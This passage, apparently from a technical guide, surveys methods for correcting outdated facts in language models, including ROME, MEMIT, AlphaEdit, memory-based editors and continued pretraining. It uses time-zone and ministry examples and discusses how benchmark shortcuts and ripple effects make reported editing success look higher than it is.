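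The evidence for where a model stores a fact is weaker than the success of the edits might suggest. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) object that the tracing restored ten neighbouring layers at once but attributed the effect to the middle one. Their method chooses layers separately for each fact, and on Llama 3 it mostly chose later layers than other methods edit. Edits can evidently work in several places, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact in the edited layers.

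### ROME step by step

Meng's team built an editing method on these findings and called it Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

1. **Locate.** Choose a middle feed-forward layer and the last token of the subject's name.
2. **Compute the key *k*.** Put the name after about 50 short random texts, run the model on each, and average the keys it produces at that token.
3. **Find the value *v*.** Search for a value that makes the model continue "The head of the ministry is" with "Clark" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The ministry is a", so that the model still describes a ministry. No weights change in this step.
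4. **Update the matrix.** Replace *W* with *W′*, where

*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *Wk* is the value the layer currently produces for the subject, so *v* − *Wk* is the change needed. *C* is a matrix that summarises which keys are common, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that *W′k* equals *v* exactly. The method is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row.

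To test this, Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a set of 21,919 edits, such as changing the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edits are deliberately false so that the new answer can't already be the more probable one. On 7,500 of them, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100.0% of edited statements and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, it still gave the old answer a higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. This test is lenient because the model can pass it and still write something other than either answer.

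ROME edits also work in only one direction. After an edit makes the model name Clark as head of the ministry, the model may still give the old answer when asked which post Clark holds. Correcting that takes a second edit.

### Where side effects come from

A small example shows how an edit to one fact can change another. Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and *C* and *W* are both the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. The subject's key is *k* = (1, 0), so its current value is also (1, 0). The edit should change this value to *v* = (1, 2), a difference of (0, 2). With *C* as the identity, the formula reduces to *W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ.

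| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8), a second fact | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 2.0) | 0.6 |
| (0, 1), a third fact | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The second fact changes 0.6 times as much as the edited fact because their keys overlap by 0.6. If Seattle's key resembles Vancouver's, an edit to Vancouver's offset will partly change Seattle's too. Only a fact whose key is at right angles to the edited key, like (0, 1), is unaffected.

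The matrix *C* reduces this effect for common keys. Suppose the Wikipedia sample gives ten times as much weight to the direction of (0.6, 0.8) as to the perpendicular direction. The formula then moves the second fact by only 0.09 of the change. But it now moves the third fact, whose key is less common in the sample, by 0.64 of the change in the opposite direction.

### Many edits at once

A government reshuffle or a reform like Vietnam's can change hundreds or thousands of facts in a day. Applying ROME to them one after another lets the small side effects add up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which calculates one update for a whole batch:

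Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the matrix to add to *W*. The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of *R* are the changes needed in their values. *C*₀ serves the same purpose as ROME's *C* and includes a setting for how strongly to protect existing facts.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that the main difference is that ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over new and old facts. In the two-dimensional example, with *C*₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula would move the edited fact only halfway to its new value and the second fact by 0.3 of the change. MEMIT makes up some of the shortfall by spreading the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8 and recalculates the remaining change before editing each one.

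After MEMIT was used to edit 10,000 real facts from the question set zsRE into GPT-J, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 27.0% before editing. When ROME was applied to the same facts one by one, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions, 19.6% on the rewordings and 0.9% on unrelated questions.

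### Restricting edits to unused directions

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this trade-off by allowing only changes that leave stored facts alone. In the example, an editor can fully protect the second fact, whose key is (0.6, 0.8), by making the update along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to that key. The edited fact still reaches its new value. However, the third fact moves by 0.75 times the intended change, in the opposite direction, and protecting it too would leave no direction for the edit. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves more room for edits, but that room is still limited.

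AlphaEdit collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix *K*₀. It calculates a projection matrix *P* that restricts an update Δ of the weights *W* to the directions these keys don't use, called their null space. When Δ*PK*₀ = 0, (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀, so every sampled fact keeps its value. In practice hardly any direction is completely unused, so the method also accepts directions that the keys use very little, and the sampled facts keep their values only approximately.

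Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in batches of 100. On CounterFact, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of edits and 94.2% of rewordings, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% after MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan obtained similar scores at this scale in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), but performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

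Locality, measured on similar subjects, fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's score fell despite its mathematical guarantee, which covers only the sampled facts. Those facts may not include the edited subject's closest neighbours.

LOKI, published in June 2026, restricts updates to directions that *W* itself maps to zero. Such directions always exist in these models because keys have more dimensions than values. The idea is that training changes *W* only along keys that occur in the training text, so a direction that *W* maps to zero was probably absent from that text. LOKI therefore doesn't need to collect statistics from a sample first. Eskandar and colleagues found that collecting them for Llama 3 takes about 56 hours on one A100 processor.

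Their theorem gives less protection than AlphaEdit's, however. It shows that *W* ignores every direction the training text left unused, but it doesn't rule out that *W* also ignores some directions the text used, so an edit could still disturb an old fact. The theorem also assumes that the keys changed little during training. The researchers found that LOKI's directions were closer to AlphaEdit's than random directions were, which makes the approach plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

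### Keeping edits in a separate memory

Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged and sends questions about edited facts elsewhere.

- **SERAC**, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores the edits as examples. A classifier decides whether a question concerns one of them. If so, a separate, smaller model answers using that edit, and otherwise the original model answers.
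- **GRACE**, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), stores a key, a replacement value and a radius for each edit. When the activations for a new question fall within the radius of a stored key, the replacement value overrides the layer's output.
- **WISE**, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), copies one feed-forward matrix and edits only the copy. For each question, it measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's, and uses the copy if the difference is above a threshold.

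A larger radius in GRACE covers more rewordings of the edited question, but also more unrelated facts. In the two-dimensional example, the second fact's key is 0.89 away from the edited one, so a radius of 0.5 leaves that fact unaffected. But a rewording of the edited question with the key (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.63 away, also falls outside the radius and gets the old answer.

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier methods couldn't achieve reliability, generality and locality together over a long series of edits. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, GRACE, an earlier method, scored 0.93 for reliability and 1.00 for locality but only 0.08 for generality. Their own method, WISE, scored 0.77 for reliability, 1.00 for locality and 0.72 for generality.

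### Suppressing the old answer

Jung and colleagues' method, LightEdit, is closer to retrieval. It stores each new fact as a sentence in an external memory and searches for the sentences most similar to the user's question. A small language model then decides which of them are relevant. If none are, the original model answers as usual. Otherwise, LightEdit adds the relevant sentences to the prompt and lowers the score of the token that would begin the old answer. In the ministry example, the model might still start its answer with "Brown" after reading a prompt that names Clark, and the lower score makes this less likely. After the first token, the model continues normally.

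In the researchers' main comparison, LightEdit scored 0.95 for reliability, 0.95 for generality and 1.00 for locality on zsRE, while AlphaEdit scored 0.91, 0.57 and 0.38. LightEdit's generality was lower on CounterFact, at 0.81.

It isn't clear how much the suppression would help newer models. In *ClashEval*, models rarely kept their own wrong answer when the document was right, which leaves little to suppress. The suppression could also do harm when the question is about the past. If a user asks who headed the ministry in 2025, the search will probably find the sentence about Clark, and the method will then suppress "Brown", the correct answer.

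### What the developers report

Eskandar and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 after 1,000 zsRE edits, made one at a time.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| LOKI | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

AlphaEdit's scores here are odd, because rewordings are normally harder than the original questions. Its reliability is also well below the 0.94 that Fang and colleagues reported after 2,000 zsRE edits to a Llama 3 model, probably because they edited in batches of 100, so the model went through 20 rounds of editing instead of 1,000. Repeated editing probably also caused MEMIT's collapse, since MEMIT handled 10,000 facts well in a single batch. A maintainer should therefore check how many separate updates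 a method was able to handle, as well as how many facts it changed.

LOKI didn't always score highest. After 75 edits to GPT-J, drawn from another question set, LOKI and WISE both scored 0.98 on reliability, but LOKI scored 0.81 on locality and WISE scored 0.99.

Other developers report much longer series of edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that its own method scored 0.87 for reliability, 0.78 for generality and 0.98 for locality after 15,000 edits to Llama 3, while AlphaEdit scored 0.02 for reliability after 7,000. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over up to 2 million edits, but its developers tested rival methods on at most 20,000 because most were too slow. All these comparisons come from the developers of the winning method, and the models are small by current standards.

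### Keeping the old value for past dates

Most of these methods replace the old object with a new one, but an outdated institutional fact needs to keep its old object and gain an end date. MEMIT's definition of a batch doesn't allow two objects for the same subject and relation, so a batch can't include "Brown until March 2026, Clark since then".

In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how well GPT-J remembered old values after an edit, using 8,820 facts whose earlier values it already knew. After a ROME edit, the model correctly answered 99.99% of dated questions about the new value, but only 2.41% of those about the old one. Their method, METO, writes both values into the model with their dates and also trains it to give the period for each. This raised the score on old values to 20% with ROME and 30% with MEMIT, but lowered MEMIT's score on new values from 99.7%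 to 86.4%.

Keeping edits in a separate memory doesn't solve the problem unless the memory records dates. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) used WISE, which stores edits this way, to enter a series of dated facts about who was the world's richest person. Afterwards, the model gave the latest name regardless of the date in the question.

*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In the layers of Llama 3 where editing takes place, the activations at the last token of a subject's name are almost the same whether the prompt mentions the old date or the new one, with a similarity of at least 0.97. In the two-dimensional example, a second key with an overlap of 0.97 would receive 97% of the change. An update at that token therefore can't give the two dates very different values.

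PRISM Edit instead searches for one value that works for both dates and relies on the model's later processing to select the right answer. The search in ROME's third step has one target, but PRISM Edit's has three: the new answer when the prompt gives the new date, the old answer when it gives the old date, and the new answer when it gives no date. The researchers tested it on TimeConflict, a set of 22,708 changes taken from Wikidata. The table shows Llama 3's percentage of correct answers after 1,000 of these facts were edited in batches of 100. The other methods received the old and new facts as separate edits.

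| Method | New value, date given | Old value, date given | Both right | New value, no date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 61.7 |

These scores are lower than those on CounterFact partly because the model had to write the right name, not just give it a higher probability than another. PRISM Edit clearly does best, but it gets both dates right for little more than a third of the facts, which isn't enough for a clock rule or a tax rate.

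The explanation is also less certain than the result. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* found that much of a date's effect passes through the tokens of the name, starting in the early layers. Huang and colleagues' own data partly supports this. When they blocked the date's influence in layers 2 to 8 of an edited model, the share of facts with both answers right fell from 74% to 23% in one test. The difference between the two sets of activations may therefore matter more than their similarity of 0.97 suggests.

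PRISM Edit's tests use whole years and only two values per fact. Vancouver's time zone would be a difficult case because it was UTC−8 in January 2026 and UTC−7 that December. A minister's post could also be difficult because it may have had five holders since the start of the training data.

Part of the difficulty is that a triple has no room for dates or exceptions. *EvoEdit* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) edits from ordinary sentences, which can include both. The method adds noise to the model's internal representations during training, so that the model learns more than the exact wording, and then merges only the most relevant weight changes into the earlier model. The test set has 16,835 edits, each with four levels of question: filling in a missing word, answering a rewording, applying a condition such as a date, and reasoning from several details, such as working out how long somebody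 held a job. Cao and colleagues report that EvoEdit substantially outperforms existing methods. But a language model wrote the test sentences and altered them to be false, so official orders, with their cross-references and commencement clauses, could be harder to edit from.

The most direct way to keep both values is to store the dates outside the weights. The method in *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) gives each edited fact a start and an end date in an external graph, which a language model consults when it answers. For Vancouver, the graph would hold UTC−8 with an end date and UTC−7 with a start date, much like the lines in the time zone database. To make a correction, a maintainer would add a new entry and put an end date on the previous one, and could read the result without querying the model.

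## What edits leave wrong, and how tests miss it

Changing Vancouver's winter offset from UTC−8 to UTC−7 also changes many other answers that depend on it. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. The table compares winter times before and after the clock changes of 2026. The last column gives the answers of an imaginary model that had only Vancouver's offset edited and applied the new value everywhere.

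| Winter question | Before 2026 | Now | After editing Vancouver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver's offset | UTC−8 | UTC−7 | UTC−7 |
| Seattle, compared with Vancouver | same time | 1 hour behind | 1 hour behind |
| Toronto, compared with Vancouver | 3 hours ahead | 2 hours ahead | 2 hours ahead |
| Calgary, compared with Vancouver | 1 hour ahead | 1 hour ahead | same time (wrong) |
| Winnipeg, compared with Vancouver | 2 hours ahead | 2 hours ahead | 1 hour ahead (wrong) |
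| Vancouver's offset in January 2020 | UTC−8 | UTC−8 | UTC−7 (wrong) |

Before the edit, the model got Calgary and Winnipeg right by luck, because its offsets for all three cities were wrong by an hour in the same direction and the differences between them were therefore correct. Editing Vancouver alone makes both answers wrong, and a model that applies the edit consistently is the most certain to get them wrong. The maintainer has to edit Alberta and Manitoba too. The January 2020 answer goes wrong because the edit has no date.

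### Tests of ripple effects

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) proposed six criteria for judging an edit by its consequences and built a test, RippleEdits, on them. Many of their examples concern the siblings of the musician Prince, but the examples below apply the same criteria to Vancouver.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Vancouver example |
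|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a logical rule change too | Seattle is an hour behind Vancouver, so Vancouver is an hour ahead of Seattle |
| Compositionality I | The model combines the new value with other facts about that value | 18:00 UTC in January is 11:00 in Vancouver |
| Compositionality II | The model reaches the new value through another subject | The host city of the 2010 Winter Olympics is at UTC−7 in winter |
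| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject get the same answer | "Vancouver, B.C." is at UTC−7 in winter |
| Preservation | Adding one item to a list leaves the others on it | Whitehorse is still among the places at UTC−7 |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject stay the same | Vancouver is still in British Columbia |

None of the RippleEdits criteria involves a past date, so a method could get a perfect score and still give UTC−7 for January 2020. RippleEdits also tests one edit at a time, which leaves out cases like Calgary, where a second law changed in the same year.

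The test has 4,000 edits taken from Wikidata. Half are facts that volunteers had recently added or changed, and the rest are deliberately false statements about random or popular subjects. Cohen's team counted only edits that had worked and follow-up questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. ROME, MEMIT and MEND (a method that trains a second network to calculate the weight changes) still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. The edited models handled aliases well but did much worse on logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 54% of the logical questions right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

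The researchers examined 200 cases in which a ROME edit to Meta's LLaMA failed to spread. The model gave the original answer in 20.5% of them, wrote something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. A maintainer who searches only for the old value would therefore miss most of these failures.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. The models tested are all old, and the researchers found that ROME did better on larger ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

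*MQuAKE* (2023) tests models on questions that require linking several facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. In a version of the study corrected in September 2024, accuracy on such questions was 40.5% before editing and 7.4% after ROME edits, close to the 43.4% and 7.6% in the 2023 version.

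One explanation, from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, is that models tend to retrieve a fact from deeper layers when the question doesn't name the subject directly, but the usual methods edit shallow layers. A model asked for the UTC offset of "the host city of the 2010 Winter Olympics" could therefore retrieve Vancouver's old offset from a layer that the edit didn't change.

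A maintainer can find where such an answer goes wrong by testing each step separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does. For Seattle, the maintainer would ask for Vancouver's offset, Seattle's offset and the difference between them. If only the difference is wrong, the model has both facts but fails to combine them.

### Errors in the test itself

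Researchers tested many later methods for multi-step questions only on MQuAKE, usually on a subset of 3,000 cases. *DeepEdit* (2024) reported that 998 of those cases had wrong official answers once all the edits were in place, because an edit made for one case changed the correct answer to another case.

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that number and found further problems. One edit made the Ford Mustang a Nintendo product, while another made it a Fiat. In 672 cases, the written question left out part of what it was meant to ask. One asked which religion Albert Mohler follows, but the official answer was about his employer's religion.

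They also found that editing 100 cases invalidated the official answers to 67% of the subset and 76% of a companion set about changes over time, all of them cases that nobody had meant to edit. This problem doesn't affect most published scores because researchers tested only the edited cases, but that also means the scores can't show whether a method damages everything else.

Correcting the test's faulty answers widened the gap between methods more than it changed their ranking. MeLLo, the method that came with MQuAKE, stayed at about 14% on the 3,000 cases. GWalk, which Zhong's team designed to look up edited facts in a graph, rose from 36% to 57%.

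### How shortcuts inflated the scores

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that even the simplest test of whether an edit worked can overstate success. They applied six editing methods to questions that Llama 2 had answered wrongly, making each edit separately on the original model. In ordinary use, the edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly, whereas editing studies typically reported about 96%.

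Four shortcuts accounted for the difference:

- **Identical wording.** The test repeated the prompt used for the edit, with no instructions or other text around it.
- **Supplied words.** The test gave the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. One edit made "Horacio Coppola" the answer to a question about a photographer's husband. A model that got the first name wrong would still receive "Horacio" before it had to produce the surname.
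- **Cutting to length.** The test ignored anything after the length of the correct answer.
- **Partial credit.** The score was the share of matching tokens, so a half-right name earned half a point.

The researchers then removed the shortcuts one by one, using Llama 3 and 3,000 questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
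|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four shortcuts | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model writes until it stops by itself | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For ROME, more than half of the drop came from the last step. Some of the text that the models wrote after the right answer was harmless repetition, such as a physicist's name written three times, which an operator could cut off. Other text was false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A model edited with a new clock rule could fail in the same way, by giving the right offset and then an explanation based on the old one.

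Scores fell much further when the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another. Average success across six methods and three models was 9.3%. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, averaged 40.5%, but the models it had edited then got most unrelated questions wrong. The other five methods averaged about 3%. With MEMIT, each new batch of edits disrupted the earlier ones. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but success was still below 30%. Meng and colleagues reported 96.7% for 10,000 facts in GPT-J, and the stricter test used here probably explains much of the difference.

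### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing on a much larger scale. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs, called WikiBigEdit. They then updated five models of 7 to 8 billion weights in eight rounds.

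| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Collapsed within the first few hundred updates |
| WISE | Declined to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 updates |
| Further training with small added matrices | Worked well for about 100,000 updates, then declined |
| The same training, with each round's changes partly merged into earlier ones | Slower at first, but best of the weight-changing approaches after about 100,000 updates |
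| Retrieval | Nearly perfect on the updates themselves, 79% on rewordings |

Retrieval at most doubled the time needed for each answer. But the comparison favors retrieval, because the memory contained the same questions and answers used in the main test and none of the old pages that a web search returns.

Retrieval also helped little with questions that combined two updated facts. The search found both facts only 10% of the time, probably because such a question leaves out the name that connects them. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, describes a related weakness in methods that split a question into steps and look up each one in a fixed order, where one small retrieval error can spoil the result. For Seattle and Vancouver, a program that looks up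 both offsets and subtracts them is safer than either approach.

WikiBigEdit captures fewer real changes in the world than its size suggests. One of its questions asks who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, a medieval scholar, so that "change" can only be something a volunteer added or corrected in 2024. In database terms, many of these facts have a recent record time (when they were entered) but a much older valid time (when they were true). The test measures how well a method absorbs a large number of facts, but it is a weaker measure of how well the method replaces a value that has expired.

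### A theory of why edits do damage

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues proposed a mathematical reason for these collapses. They treat a layer's activations as a point that can move in thousands of directions. Across ordinary text, the point moves a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A slight shift caused by an edit may be negligible in a direction where the point usually moves a lot, but enormous relative to normal movement in one where it hardly moves.

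Their theorem gives the relative change in direction *k* as

*R*ₖ = √*n* × |*c*ₖ| / σₖ

Here *n* is the number of sample inputs, *c*ₖ is the shift that the edit causes in that direction, and σₖ/√*n* is the typical size of the activations there. Suppose the typical size is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A shift of 0.1 is 1% of the typical size in the first direction but ten times the typical size in the second. If 100 such shifts with the same sign add up, the total in the second direction is 1,000 times the typical size.

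The analysis rests on three assumptions:

1. Activations are very uneven, with some directions carrying almost no signal.
2. Each edit is small enough for a straight-line approximation of its effect.
3. The main directions stay roughly the same over a short series of edits.

The researchers' measurements partly support the first assumption. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1, the strongest direction was about 128 million times as strong as the weakest. But in most of the layers they list, the signal was spread over the equivalent of 76% to 80% of the available directions, so only a minority are very weak. The third assumption fails as edits accumulate, because the weak directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues argue that real damage could therefore be worse than the formula predicts, though this failure also means that the formula stops describing the model just when the damage becomes serious.

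The theorem is close to a definition, since dividing any shift by a very small number gives a large result. It doesn't establish that the weak directions affect what the model writes, and the researchers say that a large *R* need not mean a wrong answer. As evidence of a link, they report that *R* and performance moved in opposite directions during a series of edits. The correlation between *R* and reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but for AlphaEdit it was weak and not statistically significant. Both quantities could simply change with the number of edits. Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems fair.

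Their experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. The researchers let the models write freely, judged the answers by meaning, and added a fourth measure, portability, for questions that depend on the edited fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a series of edits to a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before answering. SCR is a retrieval method that does not change the model's weights.

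| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model got only 15.5% of the locality questions right, so AlphaEdit roughly halved its accuracy on unrelated facts. SCR was best or tied for best on every measure, but it still got fewer than half of the dependent questions right.

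Editing can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Ten ROME edits lowered the model's average score on reasoning tests, mostly mathematics, by less than three points, but after 100 edits its accuracy was close to zero. AlphaEdit caused hardly any loss after 100 edits.

An edited model could also produce the right next word and then return to the outdated fact as it wrote out its reasoning. A test that checks only the first few words wouldn't detect this.

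### When the right consequences are undefined

All these tests assume that somebody knows which answers should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that it is often impossible to say which ones should. They treat editing as belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should adjust their beliefs to new information.

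One difficulty is that a new fact can fit several possible worlds. If a reliable source reported that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The same difficulty arises with Cohen and colleagues' claim that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the language spoken there, because Romans might well go on speaking Italian.

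The usual form of an edit makes this worse because it leaves out the context. "Vancouver's winter offset is UTC−7" could mean that the province has stopped changing its clocks, so the July offset stays at UTC−7, or that the city has joined the Mountain time zone and still changes its clocks, so the July offset becomes UTC−6. The edit doesn't specify which is true, when the change began or whether it covers Victoria.

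What a model should conclude also depends on its other beliefs. If it still believes Calgary is at UTC−7 in winter, it reasons correctly when it concludes, after the edit, that Calgary and Vancouver have the same winter time. The answer is wrong because the model's information about Calgary is out of date. A tester should ask for Calgary's offset separately, so that this error isn't counted as a failure of the edit.

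Hase's team trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata facts and, as a standard for comparison, calculated how an ideal reasoner given the same data would revise its beliefs. After an edit, the language model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal reasoner's. This shows, at least in a small artificial setting, that edits can propagate poorly even when the test questions are well chosen.

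The objection is most damaging to tests built on false edits, where nobody can look up what would follow. Changes to real institutional facts are easier to test, because the law or order that makes the change usually settles its date, territory and scope. But an order can remove Brown from the ministry without naming a successor. The old answer is then wrong, and an editing method has no new value to write in its place.

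### When an edit is defensible

Defenders of editing can reasonably reply that most maintainers don't need 1,000 edits in a row. Single edits work much better. Under Yang and colleagues' realistic conditions, one ROME edit to Llama 3 succeeded 69% of the time on their own questions and 82% to 88% of the time on two older sets, with little effect on unrelated answers. These published averages count only first attempts, but a maintainer with one urgent correction can test the result, and restore the original weights and try again if it fails.

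Editing methods have also improved. AlphaEdit avoids the collapse that ROME and MEMIT suffer, and methods with a separate memory do less damage to unrelated answers. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change with the edited one. For clock rules, a maintainer could list those facts by comparing two releases of the time zone database.

But the alternatives to editing are also easiest to use when only a few urgent facts need correcting. If the training data includes the newer value, a date in the prompt may be enough to make the model give it, as Hossain and colleagues found for some office-holders. If it doesn't, an operator can write the correction into the prompt, as Anthropic did for the closed helpline. The correction takes one sentence, leaves the weights unchanged and can include a date. With many facts, editing becomes unreliable and retrieval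 is the better choice.

This leaves a narrow use for editing, mainly where a developer controls the weights but not the prompt or the connection. An example is a model that runs offline on customers' devices, inside applications that other companies have written. Even there, an edit seems defensible only under these conditions:

- The facts are few, and the developer makes all the edits in one update to a clean copy of the original weights.
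- An official document settles the new value, its effective date and its scope.
- Somebody has listed the answers that should change and those that should not, including answers about earlier dates.
- The edited model passes those questions while writing freely, with its reasoning switched on if it has any.
- The developer keeps the original weights, and drops the edit once a newly trained model makes it unnecessary.

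A helpline's new telephone number could meet all five, because few other facts depend on it and hardly anyone needs the old number. Vancouver's clock rule would probably fail the fourth, because the model has to keep UTC−8 for past winters, use UTC−7 for later ones and get the differences from other cities right. An offline application that needs the rule should carry a copy of the time zone database and convert times with a program.

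## Updating a model by further training on new documents

A developer can resume training a model on newer text when too many facts have changed to edit one at a time, as when a government rewrites its tax code or redraws its provinces.

Developers can train the model further on three kinds of text. Continued pretraining uses ordinary new documents, such as web pages. Synthetic document training uses articles written by another model to state a chosen fact in many ways. Question-and-answer fine-tuning uses questions paired with the replies the model should give.

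### Continuing the original training

Continued pretraining trains a model to predict the next word in new documents, as it did in its original training. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tried it on six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions taken from daily news.

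Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.09, for OLMo2-7B. The researchers reported the best of several training runs for each model, so these figures somewhat overstate the typical gain. Scores on thirteen tests of general ability hardly changed.

But updating also caused many negative flips, which are questions the old model answered correctly and the updated model gets wrong. On true-or-false questions about recent events, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16.0% and 14.2%. Across 191 comparisons, models lost about 0.6 right answers for each additional one they gained. Some of these flips must be changed guesses, since guessing on a true-or-false question gives the right answer half the time.

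The training needed modest amounts of data and computing power for models of this size. Six billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens of lower quality, and a single machine with eight processors was enough. In two models the researchers tracked, performance levelled off within the first third of training.

The researchers also tested LoRA, which freezes the original weights. For each large weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 128 trains about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA matched full training at that rank or higher. It used less memory but was no faster. A developer can undo the update by removing the added matrices.

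Further training on text in a country's language doesn't necessarily update a model's knowledge of that country's laws. The National Library of Norway trained Google's Gemma 4 further to make a Norwegian model, Borealis 2. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, asked both models for amounts and limits in Norwegian law that had taken effect by January 2025. Borealis 2 gave an outdated value in 25 of 444 interpretable answers and Gemma 4 in 26 of 468, or 5.6% each. Most of the other answers were wrong in other ways, and Borealis 2 got only 14 right. The training included much besides law, so the study doesn't test training on new statutes, but it suggests that general text can't be assumed to cover them.

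### How much old text to replay

Five of Öncel's six models also improved on questions about events before the cutoff. The researchers attribute this to the new web crawls, in which 60–70% of the addresses had already been visited by earlier crawls. The models were therefore trained on old material again along with the new. Developers can do this deliberately by mixing older documents into the training text, a method called replay.

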